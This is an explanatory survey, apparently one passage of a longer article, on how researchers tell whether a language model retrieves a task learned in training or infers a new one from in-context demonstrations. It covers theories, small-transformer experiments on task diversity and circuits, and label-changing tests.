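# Detecting whether a language model retrieves a known task or infers a new one

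## What is the difference between retrieving a task and inferring one?

Large language models can carry out a task after reading only a few examples of it, with no further training. Researchers have argued since about 2020 over how they do this. The model may retrieve a task it learned in training, using the examples only to identify which one. Or it may infer a new task by working it out from the examples.

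A task here is a mapping from inputs to outputs, such as "give the antonym" or "add in base 9". *Beyond Prediction* (2026) describes it as a concept c that generates every example, so each output yᵢ equals c(xᵢ). The model must produce c(x) for a new input x without being told what c is.

Suppose a user types three word pairs, hot → cold, wet → dry and big → small, and then the single word "tall". A model can reach the obvious continuation, "short", by selecting "give the antonym", a task that appears many times in its training text through dictionaries and school exercises. But the same pairs also fit an invented rule, "give the antonym, unless the word begins with a vowel, in which case repeat the word". Both rules give "short" for "tall", so we can't tell from the answer which one the model is following. *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models* (2022) uses the term task ambiguity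 for cases like this, where the examples do not single out one intended task. If the user adds a fourth pair, up → up, the plain antonym rule no longer fits. A model that then completes "old" with "old" is following a rule that probably appears nowhere in its training text, though it may have built the rule from things it learned there (opposites, vowels, copying).

### How a model takes in examples

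In pretraining, developers run a model over a very large body of text and adjust its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that it gives more probability to the token (a word or piece of a word) that actually comes next. A user later gives the model a text, called the prompt, which may include input-output examples, called demonstrations. In-context learning is performing a task from demonstrations or instructions in the prompt, without any change to the weights. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) popularised the term in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, which presented GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights. They typically gave it 10 to 100 demonstrations at a time.

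Since the weights do not change, the demonstrations can affect the output only through the activations, the numbers that the model computes for a particular prompt. These models are transformers, which keep a vector, or list of numbers, for every position in the text and pass these vectors through a stack of layers. The largest GPT-3 has 96 layers. Within a layer, attention heads move information from earlier positions to the current one. Each head assigns a weight to every earlier position and takes a weighted combination of the information there. A feed-forward part then transforms each position separately. Both parts add their results to the position's vector, and the running total is called the residual stream. In the word-pair prompt, "cold" and "dry" can affect what the model writes after "tall" only through attention.

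### Recall, retrieval, recombination, inference

Brown and colleagues left open whether GPT-3 learned tasks from its demonstrations or recognised them. They described a spectrum from training examples just like the test, through the same task in another format, to a skill learned entirely from scratch. They guessed that unscrambling words was near the from-scratch end and that translation had to come from pretraining. Four points along such a spectrum need their own names.

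Answer recall means reproducing a memorised answer to a particular question. Test questions circulate on the web and so end up in training text. In *Retrieval Or Holistic Understanding?* (2024), models solved a large share of the questions in TriviaQA, a trivia collection, and GSM, a set of school arithmetic problems, without the passage that was supposed to supply the answer. This suggests recall but doesn't prove it, because some questions may have contained everything needed to solve them. If the numbers in a memorised problem are changed, the stored answer is wrong, but a stored procedure still works.

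A model retrieves a task when it uses the prompt to select a mapping it has already learned. The standard example comes from *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021). After "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", GPT-3 continues "Marie Curie was" with "Polish". Biographies routinely go from name to nationality, so the demonstrations only have to indicate which of the many possible facts about Curie to give.

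Recombination builds a new task out of stored parts. In *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, Ye, Jia and Ren (2025) showed six models sums whose answers were all too large by one, such as 1+1=3 and 2+2=5, and then asked for 3+3. All six learned to answer 7 at least some of the time, and they improved with more demonstrations. The model Gemma-2, with 9 billion weights, reached 86% accuracy from 16 demonstrations. The researchers then replaced the outputs of six of its attention heads with those heads' outputs on ordinary addition. Accuracy on the shifted task fell to zero, and the model did ordinary addition perfectly. Replacing six heads chosen at random changed little. So the stored skill of addition was intact, and a few heads carried over an extra step, "add one", from the demonstrations.

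A model infers a task when it works out from the prompt a mapping it did not learn in training. The clearest example is an artificial one from *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022). Each prompt has its own linear function f(x) = w·x, where w is a list of 20 random numbers. The prompt shows some inputs with their values, and the model has to predict the value at a new input. A new w will almost never match one from training, so the model cannot find the answer by retrieving a stored w.

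Recombination covers a lot of ground between retrieval and inference, and Hahn and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory of Emergent In-Context Learning as Implicit Structure Induction*, offer a way to measure it. They model text as the product of a grammar whose operations, such as "capital of", combine freely. A task then has a description length D, the number of nodes in the tree of operations that expresses it. They prove that an ideal next-word predictor, answering a series of prompts with more and more demonstrations, makes a total number of errors of at most the order of

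R + D

where R measures how much more complex it is to repeat an operation over many inputs than to apply it once. A task that is a single stored operation has a small D and should need few demonstrations. One that needs a long chain of operations can cost more errors before the predictor settles on it. The theorem concerns an ideal predictor with unlimited training data, so it cannot supply error counts for any real model. It does make plausible that the middle of the spectrum is a matter of degree.

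### Task recognition and task learning

A different division, and one that is easier to test, comes from Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*. They ask which part of the demonstrations the model uses. In task recognition, the model identifies the task from the inputs and the labels as two separate collections, and then applies what it knew from pretraining. Formally, when only task recognition is at work,

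p(y | x, {(xᵢ, yᵢ)}) = p(y | x, {xᵢ}, {yᵢ})

The difference can be expressed by comparing two probabilities of answer y to a new input x. The first is conditioned on the demonstrations as input-label pairs, and the second on the same inputs and labels without information about which label belongs to which input. If the two are equal, shuffling the labels does not change the probability of y. For example, film reviews and the words "positive" and "negative" are enough to suggest sentiment classification, even if every label is on the wrong review. Task learning is the additional effect of the pairing, which lets the model pick up a new mapping from inputs to labels. Pan and colleagues based their experiments with random labels and with abstract symbols as labels on this contrast.

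The distinction between task recognition and task learning only partly matches the distinction between retrieval and inference. Take the inputs hot, cold, wet and dry. "Give the antonym" turns them into cold, hot, dry and wet, and "repeat the word" gives the same four words in a different order. Both tasks have the same set of inputs and the same set of outputs, so a model that tells them apart from demonstrations must use how inputs are paired with outputs, which goes beyond task recognition. Yet a large model has surely stored both tasks, so choosing between them is still retrieval. Sensitivity to the pairing is therefore necessary for inference, at least where demonstrations are the only source of information about the task, but it is far from enough to prove it.

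### Selecting a concept or running a learning algorithm

The most developed theory of retrieval is the one Xie and colleagues proposed. They imagine that each training document has a hidden concept behind it, which governs how the text moves from one item to the next. In a biography the text goes from name to nationality to occupation. A model that predicts such documents well has to infer the concept from the opening sentences, and the same habit serves it when it reads a prompt. Its prediction is an average over concepts:

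p(output | prompt) = ∫ p(output | concept, prompt) · p(concept | prompt) d(concept)

Every demonstration shifts the second factor, the probability of each concept given the prompt. If r is the average log-likelihood ratio, per demonstration, between some wrong concept and the true one, then after n demonstrations the wrong concept has a relative weight of about exp(n·r). If r is negative, that weight shrinks towards zero, and in the end only the true concept contributes. However, prompts contain transitions that would be unlikely in ordinary documents, such as "German" followed by "Mahatma Gandhi" in a biography. Xie and colleagues prove that the model still selects the true concept when the information within each demonstration outweighs the error from these transitions.

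Their proof assumes that the prompt's concept belongs to the family from which the training documents came. In their experiments, a small transformer trained on text from five concepts improved with more demonstrations when the prompts used those concepts, but failed when the prompts used five new ones. Training on only five concepts may have given the model no reason to learn anything broader. Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023), in *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, extended the theory to more general mixtures of tasks and to imperfect pretraining, and showed that a moderate number of demonstrations is enough. They conclude that in-context learning is more a matter of identifying a task than of learning it. But their theorem also covers only tasks that were part of the training mixture, and their conclusion depends heavily on that assumption.

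The rival account starts from the fact that a prompt full of examples looks like a small training set. Perhaps the forward pass, the single run of the prompt through the layers, carries out a learning algorithm on it. Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, worked this out for linear functions. One step of gradient descent, the usual method for training a model, changes the current guess w in proportion to its error on an example (x, y):

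w′ = w − 2α[(w·x − y)x + λw]

Here α sets the size of the step and λ penalises large values of w. They proved that a transformer with suitable weights can compute the prediction after one such step in a fixed number of layers, and that stacking more layers gives more steps. w is a small model held in the activations, and the transformer's own weights never change. They then trained transformers on random linear functions of eight variables. On noiseless data, the predictions agreed closely with ordinary least squares, the standard way to fit a linear function. They also found preliminary signs that the late layers encode w.

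Researchers have not settled how far this carries over to models trained on ordinary text. Akyürek and colleagues trained their transformers directly on regression problems. Wies and colleagues object that such constructions don't explain why pretraining on natural text would produce weights that perform gradient descent. Maleki, Sen and colleagues (2026), reviewing the field in *High-Dimensional Statistics*, still describe it as debated whether each layer performs one step of gradient descent.

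The two accounts can also both be true of the same model, because one describes which function the model computes and the other describes the steps. As Akyürek and colleagues made their transformers larger, the predictions approached those of a Bayesian estimator, which weighs every possible w by its probability given the examples. Fitting a line with a penalty on large w gives exactly the same answer as Bayesian inference under a Gaussian prior. One objection is that real language models are not Bayesian at all. *AutoElicit* (2024) relays a finding that they violate the martingale property, a consistency condition that Bayesian predictions must meet when the order of the data is irrelevant. That would count against the formula as an exact description, but a model could still select among stored tasks in some rougher way.

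Retrieval and inference differ in the range of tasks the model searches over, rather than in whether the model is "Bayesian" or "learning". *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with two Bayesian predictors that differ only in their prior. The memorising predictor assumes that the current task is one of the training tasks, while the generalising predictor assumes that it is a new draw from the wider family of tasks.

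### The redescription problem

The main conceptual difficulty is that any inferred task can count as a retrieved one if it is described more abstractly. The transformer that fits a new w did not see that w in training, so it seems to infer the task. But it was trained only to fit linear functions, so one can equally say that it retrieved the task "fit a linear function to these points" and computed the new w as an intermediate result. The word-pair rule can likewise be described as an instance of "apply a familiar operation, with an exception that depends on spelling". At the most abstract level, every task is an instance of "continue the pattern", which every language model has practised from the start, so no task is new. Pan and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their discussion of limitations. They write that a model might acquire a new mapping by implicit gradient descent or by tracing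 patterns back to concepts from pretraining, and that either could be considered "an advanced form" of task recognition.

Conversely, if tasks are defined in enough detail, including the format and the particular words, almost every prompt presents a new task.

Looking inside a model helps distinguish retrieving a task from inferring one, but it doesn't settle the question, because both can use the same machinery. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) identifies a circuit in small transformers, the task recognition head, that pools the examples into one vector representing the task. The same circuit can also support generalisation, under tighter constraints. Researchers must still decide what counts as one stored task before they can call the circuit's behaviour retrieval. Description length also depends on a prior choice, since Hahn and Goyal measure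 it relative to a given set of operations.

The distinction is therefore usable only relative to a stated set of known tasks. Call the set K. It lists tasks that the model acquired in training, each as a definite mapping, and it comes with the permitted ways of joining them, such as applying one after another. Then:

- A model retrieves a task, relative to K, when it uses the prompt to select a member of K. On a prompt whose task lies outside K, it will tend to fall back on members that fit roughly.
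- It recombines when it performs a task outside K that the permitted joins can build from members of K.
- It infers when it performs, on inputs the prompt did not show, a task that lies outside K and that those joins cannot build.

Maleki and colleagues make much the same distinction for linear regression. When a model is pretrained on k functions, they call in-context learning retrieval-based if the prompt uses one of the k, and "true" if it uses another function. For the definition here, knowing whether the function was in pretraining is not quite enough. A model with a general method for fitting lines will also succeed on the k functions it has seen. Success on those functions is compatible with either explanation, so the informative prompts are mostly those that use other functions.

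Under this definition, the same answer from the same model can count as retrieval, recombination or inference, depending on K. If K contains addition and "add one", and allows one to follow the other, then Gemma-2 recombined when it answered 7. If K contains only addition, it inferred. If some web page in the training text drilled off-by-one sums, and K includes that task, the model may simply have retrieved it. This dependence is acceptable as long as K is stated, but people who assume different Ks cannot settle a dispute. A researcher who trains a small model on k functions can list them all. Nobody can write down K in full for a model trained on much of the web, so a claim that it inferred a task is only as strong as the evidence that the task and its near relatives were missing from the training text.

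## Can the two be told apart when every training task is known?

When a researcher makes up all the training data for a small transformer, K is a list the researcher already has. The researcher can train the transformer from scratch on that list, prompt it with tasks on and off the list, and compare its outputs with those of two predictors. The memorising predictor assumes the task is on the list, while the generalising predictor assumes it is a fresh draw from the wider family. The transformer is retrieving relative to K if its outputs closely match the memorising predictor's, and inferring if they closely match the generalising predictor's on unlisted tasks.

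### The two predictors for linear regression

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, worked out both predictors for the case where each task is a list of numbers w. Each demonstration consists of an input x and an output y, which equals w·x plus random noise with variance σ². The memorising predictor estimates w as a weighted average of the training tasks w₁, w₂ and so on:

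ŵ = Σᵢ pᵢwᵢ, with pᵢ proportional to exp(−Eᵢ / 2σ²)

Here Eᵢ is the sum of task i's squared errors (y − wᵢ·x)² on the demonstrations, and the weights pᵢ add up to one. This applies the Bayesian account of retrieval to a list of tasks that are all equally likely beforehand.

The generalising predictor makes no use of the list. It assumes that each number in w comes from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and variance τ². The best estimate is then the penalised least-squares fit mentioned earlier, known as ridge regression:

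ŵ = (XᵀX + (σ²/τ²)I)⁻¹Xᵀy

X holds the demonstration inputs, y holds their outputs, and I is the identity matrix. If each input x is a single number, this reduces to ŵ = Σxy / (Σx² + σ²/τ²).

Suppose the training list contained two tasks, the lines through the origin with slopes 1 and 3. Let the noise variance be 0.25 and the prior variance τ² be 1. The prompt contains the points (1, 2.4) and (2, 4.8), which lie on a line of slope 2.4, and each predictor must estimate the value at x = 3. The squared errors total 9.8 for slope 1 and 1.8 for slope 3, so the weights are proportional to exp(−19.6) and exp(−3.6). Slope 3 is therefore about nine million times as probable as slope 1, and the memorising predictor predicts 9.0, although neither point lies on the line of slope 3. The generalising predictor divides Σxy = 12 by 5.25 to get a slope of 2.29, so it predicts 6.9, fairly close to the true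 value of 7.2.

Two other prompts for the same pair of predictors show why one prompt is never enough:

| True slope | Demonstrations | True value at x = 3 | Memorising predictor | Generalising predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4 | (1, 2.4), (2, 4.8) | 7.2 | 9.0 | 6.9 |
| 3 (on the list) | (1, 3), (2, 6) | 9.0 | 9.0 | 8.6 |
| 2 | (1, 2), (2, 4) | 6.0 | 6.0 | 5.7 |

The memorising predictor is more accurate on listed tasks, so training on a fixed list rewards memorising. But it is also more accurate on slope 2, which is not on the list, because slopes 1 and 3 fit the points equally badly and their average happens to be 2. A correct answer on a new task therefore doesn't by itself show inference. Researchers have to average over many random tasks and check which predictor the model's outputs follow, including when that predictor is wrong.

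### How many tasks it takes

Raventós and colleagues trained eight-layer transformers on tasks of eight numbers each, with up to 16 demonstrations per prompt, and varied the length of the list of training tasks. With up to about 64 tasks, the transformers matched the memorising predictor, doing very well on listed tasks and poorly on new ones. With longer lists, they diverged from that predictor and did much better than it on new tasks. This is odd because the training objective only rewarded accuracy on listed tasks, so the transformers were falling short of the best possible solution, which was the memorising predictor.

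The transformers differed most sharply when the researchers trained them on more sequences from the same tasks. With up to 2¹⁴ (16,384) tasks, extra training eventually moved their predictions towards those of the memorising predictor, but from 2¹⁵ (32,768) tasks it moved them towards ridge regression, even though by then each task had already appeared in nearly 4,000 sequences. A smaller transformer's threshold was between 2¹¹ and 2¹² tasks, and training it four times as long did not change that.

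Raventós and colleagues tested whether the larger lists had only blurred the model's memory, so that thousands of stored tasks ran together. They built a memorising predictor that treats each stored task as a small cloud of possibilities, and tuned the size of the clouds for the best results on new tasks. The transformers still beat it. The lists also did not cover the space of possible tasks. As the number of dimensions went from 8 to 16 to 32, the threshold rose only from roughly 2¹⁴ to 2¹⁵ to 2¹⁶, while the number of tasks needed to cover the space grows exponentially. In *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention*, Lu, Letey and colleagues (2025) derived a similar transition for a simplified transformer, in a limit where the number of tasks grows in proportion to the dimension.

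### Models that generalise first and memorise later

The length of training matters as well as the number of training tasks. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, trained transformers to label images of handwritten characters. Each training prompt contained the query's character with its label, so a model could copy the label from the prompt. The labels also stayed the same throughout training, so a model could store them in its weights instead. For the test, the researchers gave the characters new labels at random, so a model had to use the prompt to answer correctly. Accuracy on this test rose and then declined while the training loss kept falling. Earlier experiments had stopped after 500,000 steps, before accuracy peaked, whereas Singh and colleagues trained for up to 50 million. Deeper models did not keep the ability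 longer. Training on more classes of character slowed the decline, and penalizing large weights seemed to prevent it.

Wurgaft and colleagues found this transient generalisation in linear regression, classification, and guessing the mix of coloured balls in an urn. They scored each model from 0 (matches the generalising predictor) to 1 (matches the memorising one). In the worked example, a model that answered 7.4 would score about 0.25. With lists of medium length, models started near 0 and moved towards 1 during training.

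Their explanation treats a model's output as a blend of the two predictors. After N training steps, the log-odds in favour of the memorising predictor are

γN^(1−α)·ΔL − ΔC

ΔL is how much lower the memorising predictor's loss is on the training tasks, and ΔC is how much more complex that predictor is. Wurgaft and colleagues estimated complexity by compressing the code and data that each predictor needs, which for a memorising predictor includes the whole list of training tasks. Early in training, ΔC dominates and the model generalises. Later the ΔL term can outgrow it, which favours memorising. The researchers fitted three constants in each setting (γ, α and an exponent within ΔC), and the blend of the two predictors then accounted for 97% of the variance in the transformers' predictions for linear regression. Wider models memorised more, and in the fit this came from a smaller penalty for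 complexity.

In the urn experiments, even models with many training tasks drifted slowly towards memorising them, contrary to Raventós and colleagues. The time until a model crossed over grew more than proportionally with the number of tasks, and it could become infinite once the two predictors give nearly the same outputs. Part of the apparent threshold may therefore only reflect training runs that were too short to reach the crossover. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) describes a simpler system in which the error on new tasks rises during training with 10 training tasks but falls steadily with 100.

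### A separate circuit for each strategy

Comparing outputs doesn't show whether retrieval and inference are different computations inside the model. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy answered this question for two-layer transformers. Each task was a Markov chain, a system that moved between ten states according to a table of the probabilities of each next state given the current one. The prompt was a sequence of states from one chain, and the model predicted the next state.

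Suppose a chain produces the sequence A B A B A B A. If the model only counts how often each state occurs, it gives B a probability of 3/7 of coming next. If it counts which state follows which, it predicts B with certainty, because B has followed A every time. The model can use either kind of count directly as its prediction, which generalises to any chain, or use it to identify one of the stored chains and predict from that chain's table, which is memorising. The two kinds of count and two uses give four strategies, and the transformers went through phases that matched each of them.

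All the transformers first predicted from the frequencies of single states. Those trained on few chains then learned to identify the chain, at first from single-state frequencies and gradually from pairs of states. Those trained on many chains switched abruptly to predicting from pair counts, which is the best strategy for new chains.

To find the circuits, the researchers cut the connections between the model's components one at a time, replacing the signal on each with its average, and measured how much the output changed. The two pair-based circuits turned out to be quite different:

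- **Generalising from pairs.** The first attention layer writes the previous state into each position. The second layer searches for earlier positions whose previous state matches the current one, and averages the states it finds there. This is an induction head, a circuit that researchers had already identified in large language models.
- **Memorising from pairs.** The first layer again collects pairs of neighbouring states, and a feed-forward part turns each pair into a vector. The second attention layer then averages these vectors over the whole sequence, with no search for a match. A second feed-forward part takes the average and the current state, and produces the next-state probabilities.

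The two circuits for single states are simpler. Both average over the sequence in the first attention layer. The generalising circuit converts this average directly into a prediction, while the memorising circuit combines the average with the current state and looks up a stored table.

The averaged vector in the memorising circuit is a task vector, similar to those that researchers have extracted from large language models. Gibson, Cui and Reddy tested its role by patching, which copies an internal state from one run of the model into another. They ran the model on a sequence from chain A, but replaced its task vector with one from a chain B sequence. The model then predicted according to B's table, though the current state still came from A's sequence. They also trained linear decoders on the task vectors and found that the vectors mainly carry the probability of each stored chain, not the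 pair counts. These results are strong evidence of retrieval, in which the vector selects a stored table and a later component applies it.

### Two thresholds

The number of training chains determines which circuit wins, and Gibson, Cui and Reddy found two thresholds with different causes.

The lower threshold, at about 94 chains, results from competition between the induction head and memorisation. The induction head takes about the same time to form however many chains there are, while memorising takes longer when there are more. Whichever circuit predicts better early on receives most of the further training. At 94 chains, the outcome depended on the random starting weights. Of 64 otherwise identical models, some generalised early and others still had not after 50,000 steps. Slowing the induction head's learning roughly doubled the threshold, and speeding up memorisation by giving the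 model each chain's identity raised it tenfold.

The upper threshold, at about 7,000 chains, seems to come from limited capacity. Between the two thresholds, a model generalises first and later switches to memorising, and the switch takes longer as the number of chains approaches 7,000. Above that, the researchers expect the model to generalise indefinitely. They could not observe this directly, so they extrapolated from the time models took to switch. Extrapolating instead from the share of chains that the models had memorised gave a threshold of about 5,000. In a simplified version of the memorising circuit, the limit depended mainly on the size of the task vector and on the part that turns it into predictions. Removing one hidden layer from that part cut the limit by a factor of ten.

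An upper threshold of this kind would resolve some of the earlier disagreement. Raventós and colleagues could be right that long enough lists prevent memorising permanently, and Wurgaft and colleagues could also be right that many apparently stable models would eventually memorise.

The memorising circuit, which is the task recognition head mentioned earlier, can also generalise. The stripped-down version has no induction head and can only average pairs into a task vector. It still predicted new chains almost as well as the ideal generalising predictor when the vector had room for all the pair statistics (about 100 numbers for ten states) and the model trained on enough different chains. A full transformer behaved similarly when the researchers forced its second attention layer to average. With few training chains, the circuit distinguished between stored chains instead, even when the vector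 was large enough to hold the statistics. Finding a task vector in a model, or patching one successfully, therefore doesn't show that the task came from storage unless one also knows what the vector encodes.

### Generalising as unfinished memorising

Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, argue that the generalising solution is roughly a simplified version of the memorising one, and that a model that generalises simply hasn't finished fitting its training data. They studied the linear regression tasks of Raventós and colleagues using kernel machines, which predict by comparing a new prompt with the training prompts. The measure of similarity is fixed, so these models cannot develop new internal features or circuits.

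A kernel machine of this type learns simple parts of a function before complicated ones. Turnbull and Simon wrote the memorising predictor as a sum of polynomial terms and worked out the order in which the machine learns them. It first learns the average of the training tasks. It then learns a term of degree three, which multiplies each demonstration's input by its output, adds the products, and multiplies the sum by the new input. In the worked example this gives (1 × 2.4 + 2 × 4.8) × 3 = 36, and ridge regression divides that by 5.25 to reach 6.9. With many random demonstrations the divisor hardly changes from prompt to prompt, so dividing by a constant works nearly as well, and the machine at this stage is doing something close to ridge regression. It learns terms of higher degree last. These depend on accidental features of the training list, such as its skewness, and pull the predictions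 towards listed tasks.

This explains transient generalisation without competition between circuits. It also means that task diversity depends on the statistics of the task list, not just its length. A longer random list helps because its statistics are closer to those of a Gaussian distribution, which has no higher-order terms to learn. A short list with the right statistics should work just as well. Turnbull and Simon demonstrated this with four tasks in three dimensions, chosen to have an average of zero and equal spread in all directions. A network with fixed random features generalised almost perfectly from them and had not begun to memorise after a billion samples.

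They then tested the idea on 12-layer transformers, which do learn features. Each transformer trained on a list of 256 tasks, and the lists differed mainly in their kurtosis, which measures how heavy a distribution's tails are. With an ordinary random list, the transformer first generalised and then memorised. With reduced kurtosis it memorised later, and with zero kurtosis it kept generalising throughout training. Since every list had the same number of tasks, that number cannot fully explain the threshold.

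The implications for Gibson, Cui and Reddy's race are less clear. Kernel machines show that a model can generalise and then memorise without having circuits, but the transformers trained on Markov chains did have circuits, and slowing one of them moved the threshold. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, found that the two strategies in their models competed but shared parts, and that in-context learning could emerge quickly only because the strategy that later replaced it was already developing. Feature learning also affects the result somewhat. In *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (2026), more varied training tasks helped a kernel learner with new tasks but reduced its accuracy on the training tasks, while a learner that could adapt its features mostly improved.

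Turnbull and Simon limit their claim to linear regression with Gaussian inputs. Even if it held more widely, retrieval and inference would still differ, because a model that stops at the degree-three term performs tasks outside K, regardless of why it stops there.

### Unseen groups and chains of known tasks

In linear regression, a new task differs from the old ones only in its numbers. Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) also varied the structure of the task in *In-Context Algebra*. They used finite groups, which are finite sets of elements with a multiplication table that obeys certain rules. Multiplying by one element, the identity, leaves every element unchanged, and each element appears exactly once in every row and column of the table. They wrote products from these tables with 16 symbols and reassigned the symbols at random in every sequence, so the model had to infer each symbol's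 meaning from the prompt.

A four-layer transformer trained on cyclic and dihedral groups of up to ten elements was nearly perfect on eight-element groups that were not in the training set, even when the prompt did not contain the product it had to predict or its reverse. Interventions on the model's internal states and tests with specially built prompts suggested that it uses a few general methods. One attention head copies the answer from an earlier occurrence of the same product or its reverse. The model also recognises the identity element and rules out answers that have already appeared in the same row or column of the group's multiplication table. Its accuracy was only about 60% when it had to chain several products together.

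This is inference if K lists the training groups, but it looks more like recombination if K lists the methods, since the model applies the same few rules to a new table. The model's results on other structures fit recombination. It did worse on quasigroups, which keep the row-and-column rule but need not have an identity, and it failed on magmas, whose tables need not follow any rule. The failure on magmas is little evidence of a weakness in the model, though, because the other entries in a truly arbitrary table contain no information about the missing one.

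Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, provide a theory of recombination. For an ideal Bayesian predictor, a task that was absent from pretraining has a prior probability of zero, and no number of demonstrations can raise it. But the predictor can still carry out the task as a series of m steps if each step is a known task. With n demonstrations of every step, the error is at most

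Σₖ (βₖe^(−αₖn) + εₖ), summed over the m steps

The rate αₖ measures how well the demonstrations distinguish step k from other known tasks, βₖ covers the difficulties that more demonstrations do not change, and εₖ is the gap between the real model and the ideal predictor. The errors add up across steps, so a large error at one step can make the whole series fail.

Tong and colleagues illustrated this with Llama 3.2, a language model with 3 billion weights. They trained it further on six-digit addition and tested it on seven-digit addition, giving it two plans to follow. The first consisted of steps it had practised, such as six-digit addition and multiplying by ten. The second required seven-digit additions along the way, and it was less stable and did worse than asking for the answer directly. Because the researchers supplied both plans, the experiment does not show that a model can find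 one by itself.

The theory's zero prior applies to the memorising predictor. The transformers trained by Raventós and colleagues solved thousands of tasks to which that predictor gives zero probability, because they did not behave like it. So a task's absence from training does not prove that a model can only solve it through known steps.

### What large models lack

Nobody can write down the memorising predictor for a large language model without a full K, or the generalising predictor without knowing the family that the training tasks came from. Raventós and colleagues concede that it is unclear how to sort a large body of text into tasks or measure how diverse those tasks are. The threshold they measured does not transfer either, because it changed with the size of the model, the dimension of the task and the penalty on large weights. The Markov chain experiments found very different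 thresholds.

"New" also has a narrow meaning in most of these experiments, where it refers to another member of a task family the model trained on. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, found that transformers trained on sufficiently diverse linear functions could handle the whole space of such functions, including parts outside the training distribution. When the functions were of a different kind, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Can In-context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-distribution Tasks?*, found that transformers tended to fit the demonstrations with a function from the training family. A request that is new to a large model may lie outside every family it trained on, and success on a new linear function is little evidence of how a model would handle such a request.

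Another difference is that small models usually train on prompts in the same format as the test, whereas the ordinary text that large models learn from contains few neat lists of inputs and outputs. In *Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers*, Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues (2026) trained a small transformer on artificial text about 256 subjects with eight attributes each, comparable to a landmark's country or year of construction. The model learned the facts, but when a prompt gave only pairs of subjects and attributes, as in "Colosseum, Italy", it almost never completed the next pair correctly. Further training on such pairs for half of the subjects fixed this for the other half too. Before that training, the model had the facts it needed but could not select the right attribute from the demonstrations. A large model that fails on an unfamiliar prompt may therefore still have the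 task stored.

Some evidence suggests that language models also switch between strategies. Chan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning*, could make a large language model rely on either the prompt or stored answers by fine-tuning it on different collections of prompts. *Dual Process Learning* (2024) reports that BERT-style language models, at different points in their training, gradually lost some of their ability to work out a word's part of speech from its context. Neither study had a list of training tasks to compare against. Tong and colleagues had the same problem when they gave Qwen3, a model with 235 billion weights, addition problems written with a multiplication sign. They could measure how well the model handled the odd notation, but they could not rule out that the notation had appeared in its training text.

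## What does changing the labels in the examples show?

One of the oldest ways to test whether a model retrieves a known task or infers a new one is to keep the demonstrations' inputs and change their labels. The test requires a familiar task, such as sentiment classification, but no access to the training data or the model's internals, so researchers can use it even when they can't list a large model's training tasks.

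### One prompt in four versions

Suppose a prompt contains four labelled film reviews, followed by the new review "I loved every minute". Suppose also, for now, that K contains sentiment classification with its usual labels but no operation for renaming or swapping them.

| Review | Correct labels | Random labels | Flipped labels | Abstract labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A joy from start to finish | positive | positive | negative | foo |
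| Dull and far too long | negative | positive | positive | bar |
| Beautifully acted | positive | negative | negative | foo |
| A waste of an evening | negative | negative | positive | bar |
| *New review, if the model retrieves* | positive | positive | positive | foo or bar, by chance |
| *New review, if the model infers* | positive | no clear answer | negative | foo |

With correct labels, retrieval and inference lead to the same answer, so accuracy can't distinguish them. Random labels should not affect a model that retrieves, but a model that infers has no pattern to find in them. With flipped labels, the two lead to opposite answers, because only a model that infers follows the flip. With abstract labels, a model that only retrieves has to guess, because nothing it learned in training connects "foo" to good reviews.

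### Random labels

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) ran the random-label test on six language models, including GPT-3, the largest, using up to 26 datasets. With 16 demonstrations, random labels lowered scores by no more than about 5 points on average. GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, kept 97% of the benefit of demonstrations on multiple-choice questions even when every answer shown was wrong, but it lost nearly 10 points on classification. In most set-ups, replacing the inputs with unrelated sentences lowered scores more, by 3 to 16 points. So the demonstrations helped mainly by showing the kind of text, the possible labels and the format, as retrieval predicts. Min and colleagues concluded that the models did not learn new tasks from the prompt, if learning means picking up how inputs correspond to labels.

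Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, looked at the probabilities models give to each answer. A model that lowers its probability of "positive" from 0.95 to 0.60 still answers "positive", so its accuracy stays the same. They tested models from the LLaMA and Falcon families on nine tasks, with as many demonstrations as the prompt could hold. When a model did better than chance with correct labels, switching to random labels almost always lowered the probability it gave to the right answer. The largest model, LLaMA-2 with 70 billion parameters, showed this on all nine tasks. The effect also grew with the number of demonstrations, so a test with 16 demonstrations and mostly small models would tend to miss it.

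Larger models therefore use the pairing of inputs and labels, though contradictory labels could simply lower a model's confidence about which stored task applies.

### Abstract and flipped labels

Pan and colleagues compared correct, random and abstract labels on 16 classification datasets, using GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT models with 350 million to 175 billion weights. The abstract labels were numbers, letters or symbols. They reassigned these labels at random for every prompt because models tended to associate even "0" with "negative", and they removed any wording that hinted at the task.

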